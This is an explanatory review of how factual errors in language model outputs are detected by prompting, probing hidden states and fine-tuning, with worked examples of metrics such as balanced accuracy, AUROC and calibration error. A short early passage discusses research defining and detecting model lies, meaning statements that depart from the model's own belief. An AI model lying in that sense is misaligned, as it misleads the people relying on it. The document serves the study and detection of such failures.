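# Prompting, probing and fine-tuning as detectors of factual errors in language model outputs

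## What counts as a factual error, and how is a detector scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers read equally smoothly whether they are true or false. A factual error is a statement in an answer that conflicts with facts about the world, such as a wrong date, an invented court case, or a book credited to someone who never wrote it. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. A person or a search program can catch many of them by looking each statement up, but this is slow and expensive, and a suitable source is not always available. Researchers have therefore built detectors that rely on the model alone. Some ask the model to judge its own statements (prompting), some train a small classifier on the model's internal activity (probing), and some train the model itself to tell true statements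 from false ones (fine-tuning).

### Errors, contradictions and lies

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" should cover. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, use it for content that conflicts with real-world facts, and distinguish this from content that conflicts with the input, such as a summary that misreports its article. A statement can conflict with only one of the two. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer matches the real-world facts but contradicts the document.

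Bang and colleagues go further and propose dropping world facts from the definition of hallucination. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. The answer is out of date but matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination under their definition. It is still a factual error, and a detector whose labels come from a web search will have to treat it as one.

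Lying is different again, because it depends on what the model itself represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that departs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it. They define a belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, without pressure to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also define lying by the model's belief but don't require intent. On their account, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour.

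A model that learned a wrong birth year from its training data will give that year when asked. The answer is an error but not a lie, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A detector of factual errors has to flag it, even though the statement matches the model's belief.

### Answers, hidden states and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers, several dozen in the models discussed here. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called a hidden state. Each layer adds adjustments to this list, and the last token's hidden state at the final layer yields the probabilities for the next token (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic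 Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). These calculations use billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one question to the next, while the model computes new hidden states for every text.

In prompting, the researcher shows the model a claim and asks whether it is correct. The score is P(True), the probability that the model gives to the word "True" as its answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, divide this probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

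In probing, the researcher runs labelled claims through the model and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict from the model's hidden states which claims are true. The model's own weights do not change.

Fine-tuning changes the model's effective weights. The researcher trains the model on labelled claims to answer "True" or "False", usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A LoRA probe is a hybrid that trains such matrices together with a linear classifier on the hidden states. It counts as fine-tuning because the added matrices change the hidden states.

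A detector can use the probabilities with which the model wrote a claim, but improbable wording is an unreliable sign of error. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these probabilities belong to a particular string of words, so a correct answer can be improbable because it has many possible phrasings, or merely because it is long. Qin and colleagues tried averages over all the tokens of a claim, averages over only the least probable ones, and versions restricted to names and other entities. None of them separated true claims from false ones better than guessing. However, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of model uncertainty, many built on token probabilities, and found a strong link with hallucination in some settings and a weak one in others.

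### What the detector judges, and where the labels come from

A detector can judge an answer as a whole when it is a name or a number. This is harder for long answers, which can contain many facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial systems for biographies and found that the average biography contained 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the system. 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

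One possible rule is to count a text as false if it contains any false claim. *DeepFact* (2026) applies such a rule to sentences to compare checkers, but it is too coarse for whole answers. In a pilot sample, Qin and colleagues took 200 long answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, and labelled 2,617 claims, or about 13 per answer. They labelled 223 of these false, which is about 8.5%. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about three answers in ten would be free of them, so a reader would learn very little from the verdict "contains an error".

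The usual unit for long answers is therefore the claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information. "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland from July 1553" contains at least three claims: that Mary was queen of England, that she was queen of Ireland, and that her reign began in July 1553. Each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

Min and colleagues built their measure, FActScore, on this unit. A language model split each biography into facts, and human annotators corrected the split. A second group of annotators then marked each fact as supported by the English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. An answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports. The researchers also automated the checking with a program that fetches Wikipedia passages and gives them to a language model, along with the fact and the question "True or False?"

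"Supported by Wikipedia" is a deliberately narrower standard than "true". When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from the search-based service PerplexityAI, seven did not contradict any particular sentence in Wikipedia. Often, Wikipedia just didn't mention something that it would be expected to mention if it were true. One of the seven was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which may well be true.

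SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends the idea beyond biographies by using the open web as its source. According to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, it extracts the claims, rewrites vague references ("her half-brother" becomes "Mary I's half-brother") and checks that each claim is relevant to the question. It then runs search queries for each claim, and a language model judges whether the results support it. Qin and colleagues used this method with Google Search to label the claims they used to train and test their detectors. The finished detectors don't search for anything, but their labels come from a language model's judgments of search results, and some of those labels are wrong.

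A smaller unit is the named entity, such as a person, place, date or citation. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this unit to flag errors while the model is still writing. A claim usually can't be checked until its sentence is complete, and splitting text into claims rewrites it, so the claims no longer line up with the original tokens, whereas an entity has a definite place in the text. The detector scores every token and gives each entity the highest score among its tokens. One limitation is that some errors contain no false entity. For example, "Edward VI succeeded Mary I" names two real monarchs but gets their order wrong.

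The labelling rules also differ, which affects every later number. Qin and colleagues call a claim hallucinated only when the search results contradict it. Obeso and colleagues also count entities for which the search found too little information. The second rule labels more of the same text as errors, including some true statements about obscure things.

### The scores

Most detectors produce a number for each claim, and a threshold turns the number into a verdict. Qin and colleagues choose the threshold that works best on a validation set, a batch of labelled claims that they hold back from training, and then report balanced accuracy on a further batch:

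balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims caught)

Guessing at random gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so does accepting every claim. Recall is the share of errors caught, and the false positive rate is the share of correct claims wrongly flagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.76 on long answers from Llama-3.1-8B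 when they ranked entities only by how improbable the model's wording was. This is clearly better than chance, unlike what Qin and colleagues found with whole claims.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that flag half the text. Obeso and colleagues therefore also report recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is the share of errors a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag one correct entity in ten. Their best detectors caught about 70% of errors in long answers.

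Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. If a detector gives 100 claims a 90% probability of being true, about 90 of them should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. The researcher sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of claims that are actually true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

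ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in bin − average stated probability in bin|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used ECE as its main measure, and it has become the usual one. A perfect score is zero, but a detector can have a low ECE without being useful. In the pilot sample, where 91.5% of the claims were true, a program that gave every claim a 91.5% probability of being true would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

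### What the scores mean when errors are rare

The share of errors in the text, the base rate, decides how a good score feels in use. Take 1,000 claims with the 8.5% error rate of Qin and colleagues' pilot sample, and a detector with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, roughly the level that Obeso and colleagues reached with entities. (The two figures come from different units and different labelling rules, so the combination is only an illustration.)

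| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| True claims | 92 | 823 | 915 |
| Total | 152 | 848 | 1,000 |

The balanced accuracy is 80%, but precision, the share of flags that are right, is only about 39% (60 of 152). The detector is still somewhat useful, because about 3% of the claims it passes are wrong, compared with 8.5% of all claims.

On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the same detector would have a precision of about 88%. Qin and colleagues balanced their pilot sample this way, keeping all 223 false claims and drawing 223 true ones at random. Balancing is sensible for comparing methods, but precision measured on a balanced set will be far higher than precision on ordinary text.

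Plain accuracy misleads in the other direction. The detector in the table is right on 88% of the claims, but a program that accepted every claim would be right on 91.5%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy instead because it does not change with the base rate. In one of their examples, which is close to the table, an automated judge checked 1,000 items, 8.3% of which violated a content rule. The judge had 76% recall and a 15% false positive rate, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 81% and a precision of 32%. Balanced accuracy suits their aim of choosing between judges, but a user cannot work out from it how many flags will be false alarms.

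When errors are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the detector in the table kept its 70% recall but wrongly flagged 1% of the true claims instead of 10%, its precision would rise from 39% to about 87%. *HalluPeer* (2026) shows the effect in 1,161 real scientific peer reviews, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A fine-tuned detector caught all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. Its balanced accuracy comes to 89%, but it flagged 272 reviews to find those 20.

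## How does prompting get a model to judge its own claims?

In prompting, the model judges a finished claim or writes further answers to compare with it. Reusing the token probabilities from the original answer would take the least compute, but this works poorly on long answers.

### The trouble with token probabilities

Token probabilities reflect a claim's wording as well as its content. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test to which they add a synonym of an existing option. A model should split its probability between the two, so each looks less certain even though the total probability of the underlying answer has not fallen.

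In their pilot sample, Qin and colleagues found no summary of the token probabilities that overcame this, whether they averaged over all tokens or only the least probable ones. The claims came from answers to LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts across 38 subject areas. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, did no better. Keeping only the entity tokens, so that words such as "the" and "of" could not obscure the signal, did not help either.

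Token probabilities did better in an earlier experiment with an older model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers ranked the sentences by average token probability and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The ranking scored 83, against 73 for a random order. When the researchers excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented from start to finish and looked only for wholly invented sentences, the ranking scored 39, against 30 for a random order. Token probabilities evidently help detect errors in some kinds of text, but not reliably.

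### Asking for a verdict: P(True)

P(True) avoids the problem of wording because the model has only two verdicts to choose from, however many ways there are to phrase the claim. Take the false claim "Mary I became Queen of England in 1558". (She became queen in 1553 and died in 1558.) Qin and colleagues' prompt tells the model to determine whether a claim is correct and to reply with exactly "True" or "False". The researcher adds the claim and reads the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "True", 0.60 to "False" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. Then:

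P(True) = p("True") ÷ [p("True") + p("False")] = 0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.33

The division removes the probability assigned to tokens that are not verdicts, such as the "The" of "The claim is…". The detector would flag the claim at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3, so the choice of threshold on validation data matters.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and one of its own answers, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it assigned to the first, called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding examples ("few-shot") improved calibration considerably, but had less effect on how well P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones.

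"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports that a model judges an answer better if it first sees several of its own answers to the same question. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The model sees five brainstormed answers, including Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and then has to say whether Monroe is correct. This improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer code and worked solutions to maths problems.

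P(True) seems fairly stable when someone repeats the question. In the dialogues tested in *Not One Belief* (2026), it ranked correct answers well and barely changed when the user asked again or agreed with the answer. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer and offered an alternative.

### Asking for a number

A researcher can also ask the model to write the probability that a claim is true. This needs no access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Qin and colleagues ask for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and give four examples in their prompt, including 1.0 for the claim that the sun rises in the east and 0.0 for the claim that humans have four arms and three heads. Given the claim about Mary, the model might write "0.85", which would be the claim's score.

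The two methods can give very different results on the same claims. The researcher calculates P(True) from the model's probabilities, whereas the model generates a stated probability like any other text. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LongFact, Qin and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 69.9% for True/False verdicts but only 53.4% for stated probabilities, which is close to guessing. They attribute the low score to overconfidence, since the model gave high probabilities to false claims. But overconfidence alone wouldn't explain so low a score, because if the model had simply added 30 points to every estimate, a higher threshold would have corrected for it. The stated probabilities must also have been similar for true and false claims.

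### Reasoning before the verdict

In the third method, the user prompts the model to explain its judgment before giving it. For the claim about Mary, the model might write that Edward VI died in July 1553, that Mary took the throne later that month, and that Elizabeth I succeeded her in 1558, and then answer "False". The model computes its verdict from text that now includes the explanation, so a date recalled there can change the verdict.

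In Qin and colleagues' tests, this raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 74.9% on LongFact and by 2.5 points on biographies. When they repeated the LongFact test with three other models, the gains were between 2.3 and 3.6 points.

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) used 12 models to look for errors in 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The errors included faulty reasoning and missed instructions as well as false facts. The openly available models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. Small changes to the prompt also altered the results, so a score for prompting depends partly on the particular prompt used.

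### Comparing the claim with further answers

Manakul and colleagues proposed SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the original request to the model many times and checks whether the new answers support a claim, rather than asking the model whether the claim is true. The idea is that a fact the model has learned well will recur across the answers, while invented details will vary.

The researchers generated 20 further answers with random sampling, so that the answers could differ. They gave each one to a language model as context, together with the sentence under test, and asked whether the context supported the sentence. "Yes" counted as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

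inconsistency = (1/N) × Σ xₙ

Here N is the number of further answers and xₙ is the result for the nth one. If 4 of 20 new biographies of Mary supported the date of 1558 and 16 did not, the inconsistency would be 0.8. Qin and colleagues use the share of supporting answers instead, which would give the claim a 0.2 probability of being true.

On the GPT-3 passages, SelfCheckGPT scored 93 on the area under the precision-recall curve for inaccurate sentences, compared with 83 for average token probability. On Qin and colleagues' claims from LongFact, however, its balanced accuracy was 69.1%, slightly below that of a single True/False question. A true but minor detail can look invented because many of the new answers will leave it out. The method also needs a capable model as the judge. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3 could check its own text, but a smaller version could not do the comparison.

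Semantic entropy uses repeated answers in a different way. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group. They then calculate the entropy over the groups:

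semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

The full method calculates each group's probability from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version counts answers. Suppose the question is when Mary I became queen, and six answers say 1553, three say 1558 and one says 1554. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten gave the same year, it would be zero. The entropy is a single score for the whole question, so 1553 and 1558 would get the same score, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores each date separately.

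For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into claims. A language model writes questions that each claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

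The main test of semantic entropy covered sentence-length answers in 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for few-shot P(True) with brainstormed answers. Grouping answers by meaning accounts for much of the success, because entropy computed over exact wordings reached only 0.691. But the grouping can go wrong. When Llama 2 gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others, the method treated the difference as uncertainty and flagged a correct answer.

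Both sampling methods depend on errors varying from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. In one of their examples, a model sometimes named the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. But if a model has wrongly learned from its training data that Mary became queen in 1558, it may give that date every time. All 20 new biographies would then support that claim, and the semantic entropy would be zero. Both methods also multiply the computation needed, since the model has to write many answers to check one.

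### Why stated confidence runs too high

Training data may be part of the explanation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human confidence, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects.

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows requests, makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, before and after instruction tuning. With confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer options, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.06 to 0.19. Using the chat format as well raised it to 0.22.

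The researchers then asked the models to rate all four options for each question, one at a time. With instruction tuning and the chat format, the ECE averaged about 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for stated percentages. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that stated 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61.

They also found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without retraining. But this bias probably doesn't explain the near-chance result on LongFact, because Qin and colleagues' prompt doesn't attribute the claims to the model.

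A model's hidden states can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost at right angles, so moving along one changes the other very little. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, so the hidden states contained relevant information even though the model's stated estimates were poor.

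Miao and Ungar then adjusted the hidden states to push each stated number towards the first probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. This is a roundabout way to detect errors, because anyone who can adjust the hidden states can use the probe's estimate directly.

Still, a model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is correct. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence estimate just after the answer, before it has to state one. When they copied the hidden state at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same place after a high-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Token probabilities explained only part of the stated confidence,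 which suggests that the model also assesses how well the answer fits the question. The stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect short trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

The two findings are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues had a larger model rate an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar asked smaller models to predict whether they would succeed. Detecting factual errors is closer to the first task.

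### Do stronger models judge themselves better?

Early results suggested that the problem would shrink as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, and self-evaluation improved with size on almost every task. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its average answer.

Kapoor and colleagues got less encouraging results two years later. They removed the answer options from MMLU, so that models had to write their own answers, and tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with zero-shot prompts. Calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate, and AUROC rose only slightly. The earlier results were best with examples in the prompt and came mainly from models without instruction tuning, so these findings do not directly contradict them. In the same year, Kamoi and colleagues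 found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, missed most of the errors they were asked to detect.

Larger models were better calibrated in some tests of stated confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one correct answer. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, but all four overstated their confidence. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the share of answers that were correct. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) also found that the calibration of stated confidence improved steadily with size, from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion-parameter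 version.

The clearest change since then has come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.084 and its reasoning counterpart had one of 0.029. AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777, although accuracy was almost the same (81% and 82%).

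Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain in calibration to reasoning habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when they removed those steps. Miao and Ungar, by contrast, found that asking for a solution and a confidence rating together made stated confidence less faithful. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model could not base the rating on its reasoning, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked for the rating afterwards.

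Some recent commercial models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of the newer models.

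Models from different developers still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the basic version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

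These newer tests mostly use short answers or multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about how well models judge claims taken from long answers. Qin and colleagues' results provide some evidence on such claims, but for older models. True/False prompting had a balanced accuracy of 69.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 73.2% with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a modest gain for a model almost nine times as large. Each model judged claims from its own answers, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort right answers from wrong ones more easily when those came from a smaller model.

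## How does a probe read errors from hidden states?

A probe does not need the model to judge a claim in words, because it reads the hidden states directly. An influential early version came from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argued that a model needs some internal representation of whether a sentence is true, because this affects which words are likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text will often explain that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets. If hidden states contain such a representation, a classifier should be able to find it. (Despite the title, the method looks for false statements and not for lies.)

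### Training a probe step by step

The researcher first collects outputs and labels them. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". To label the answers, the researchers compared each one with a reference answer, mostly using automatic rules, and left out refusals.

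Long answers have no single reference answer, so their labels are less reliable. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling program, which uses web search, by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on such labels will learn some of their mistakes.

The next step is to run each labelled text through the model and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers, called h below. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

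p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The probe is a logistic regression with 4,096 weights and one constant, so fitting it means finding 4,097 numbers. It multiplies each value in the hidden state by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and converts the sum into p, the probability of an error. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it.

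A fitting program adjusts the 4,097 numbers to reduce the binary cross-entropy (BCE), added up over the training examples:

BCE(y, p) = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item. If the probe assigns a real error a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

A small neural network can replace the single weighted sum. Azaria and Mitchell used one with three intermediate layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. With a 4,096-number input, this probe has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, 266 times as many as the linear one. Unlike a single weighted sum, it can represent cases where one value signals an error only when another value is low.

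Finally, the researcher uses validation data to choose a threshold. The choice can matter a lot when the new text differs from the training data. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on sentences made from templates and tested it on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B had written. Their probe outputs the probability that a sentence is true. With the threshold at 0.5, it accepted far too many sentences as true, so it was right only 64% of the time. They used 30% of the 245 sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 71%.

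### What the first probes achieved

The template sentences covered six topics, including cities, inventions and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell filled most of the templates from tables of facts and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They had 6,084 sentences in all and always tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training.

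The probe was right on 71% of the sentences with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. OPT-6.7B was right on 54% when asked for a verdict with a few worked examples in the prompt. The same classifier trained on representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, also reached only 54%, so the wording of the sentences probably did not reveal the labels.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and again got 83% with Llama 2. But they objected that many of the false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and unlike the mistakes that models make. So they built a set in which Llama 2 gave each false sentence a probability roughly equal to or higher than that of the true one. Accuracy fell to 77%, still well above chance.

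A further test used the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues put each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, to the model ten times and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained on these answers averaged 59% with Llama 2 and 58% with OPT-6.7B, each at its best layer. Selecting questions this way makes the test unusually hard. In ordinary use, a probe would gain from recognising which questions are difficult, but here it can't because every question has both right and wrong answers.

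### Which layer?

Azaria and Mitchell expected the layers near the input to process low-level features of the text and the last layer to focus on predicting the next token, so they tested the layers from the middle onwards. The results for Llama 2 matched this expectation, as accuracy fell from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 32. The results for OPT-6.7B were less consistent. Layer 20 was best for the template sentences, but layer 28 was best for sentences the model had written, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

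Later experiments also favour the middle and later layers, though the exact layer varies. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, got the best results on natural-language tests from layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and from layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Obeso and colleagues attach their probes 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

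Most researchers train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that does best on validation data. Liang and Wang (2025) automated this search in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. Their program tries three layers at random and uses the results to pick five more. It selected layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The exact layer may not matter much. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer for each model would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing a layer by building a probe that reads every layer at once. When they trained it on one answer per question, it beat a linear probe on the last layer by 0.1 to 2.5 AUROC points (on a scale of 100), depending on the model.

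### Which token?

The most common choice is the last token of the answer, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Orgad and colleagues found a better place. They define the exact answer tokens as the ones whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in the example about Connecticut. They measured how well linear probes detected errors at several positions, choosing the best layer for each on validation data:

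| Position of the hidden state | Mistral-7B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

These are AUROC scores for the instruction-tuned versions of both models. The gain over the last token is large on maths, but small for Llama-3-8B on trivia. Probing at the exact answer also requires locating it first, which Orgad and colleagues did using a language model with a few worked examples.

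Probes score surprisingly high at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. At that point, a probe can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it would give the same score whether the model went on to write "Hartford" or "New Haven". A probe at the exact answer can tell such answers apart. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick one answer. On trivia questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some categories. Servedio and colleagues read the last token of each sentence, which may be one reason their probes did so poorly at a similar task.

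Some results stay the same when the probe reads a different token. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) repeated its probing experiments at the last token of the answer, the token just before the exact answer, and the last token of the exact answer, and found the same trends at all three.

A researcher can also average the hidden states over all the tokens, but this tends to dilute the signal. With a linear probe, the value of w·h + b for the averaged state equals the average of its values for the individual tokens. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and w·h + b is 4 at a wrong date and −2 at each of the other 19 tokens. The average is −1.7, which gives the answer an error probability of only 0.15, compared with 0.98 for the date alone.

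### Training on entities of several tokens

Obeso and colleagues' detector scores single tokens, but their labels apply to whole entities, which can be longer than the errors they contain. In their example, the labelled phrase is "born in 2002", but perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. A simple loss would also train the probe to flag "born" and "in", which are correct.

They therefore combine a loss for single tokens with a "span-max" loss, which looks only at the highest score within each labelled phrase, or span:

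loss = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

The first sum covers all tokens i, and the second covers the labelled spans s. Tokens outside any span have the label 0. They greatly outnumber the tokens inside spans, so the weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest.

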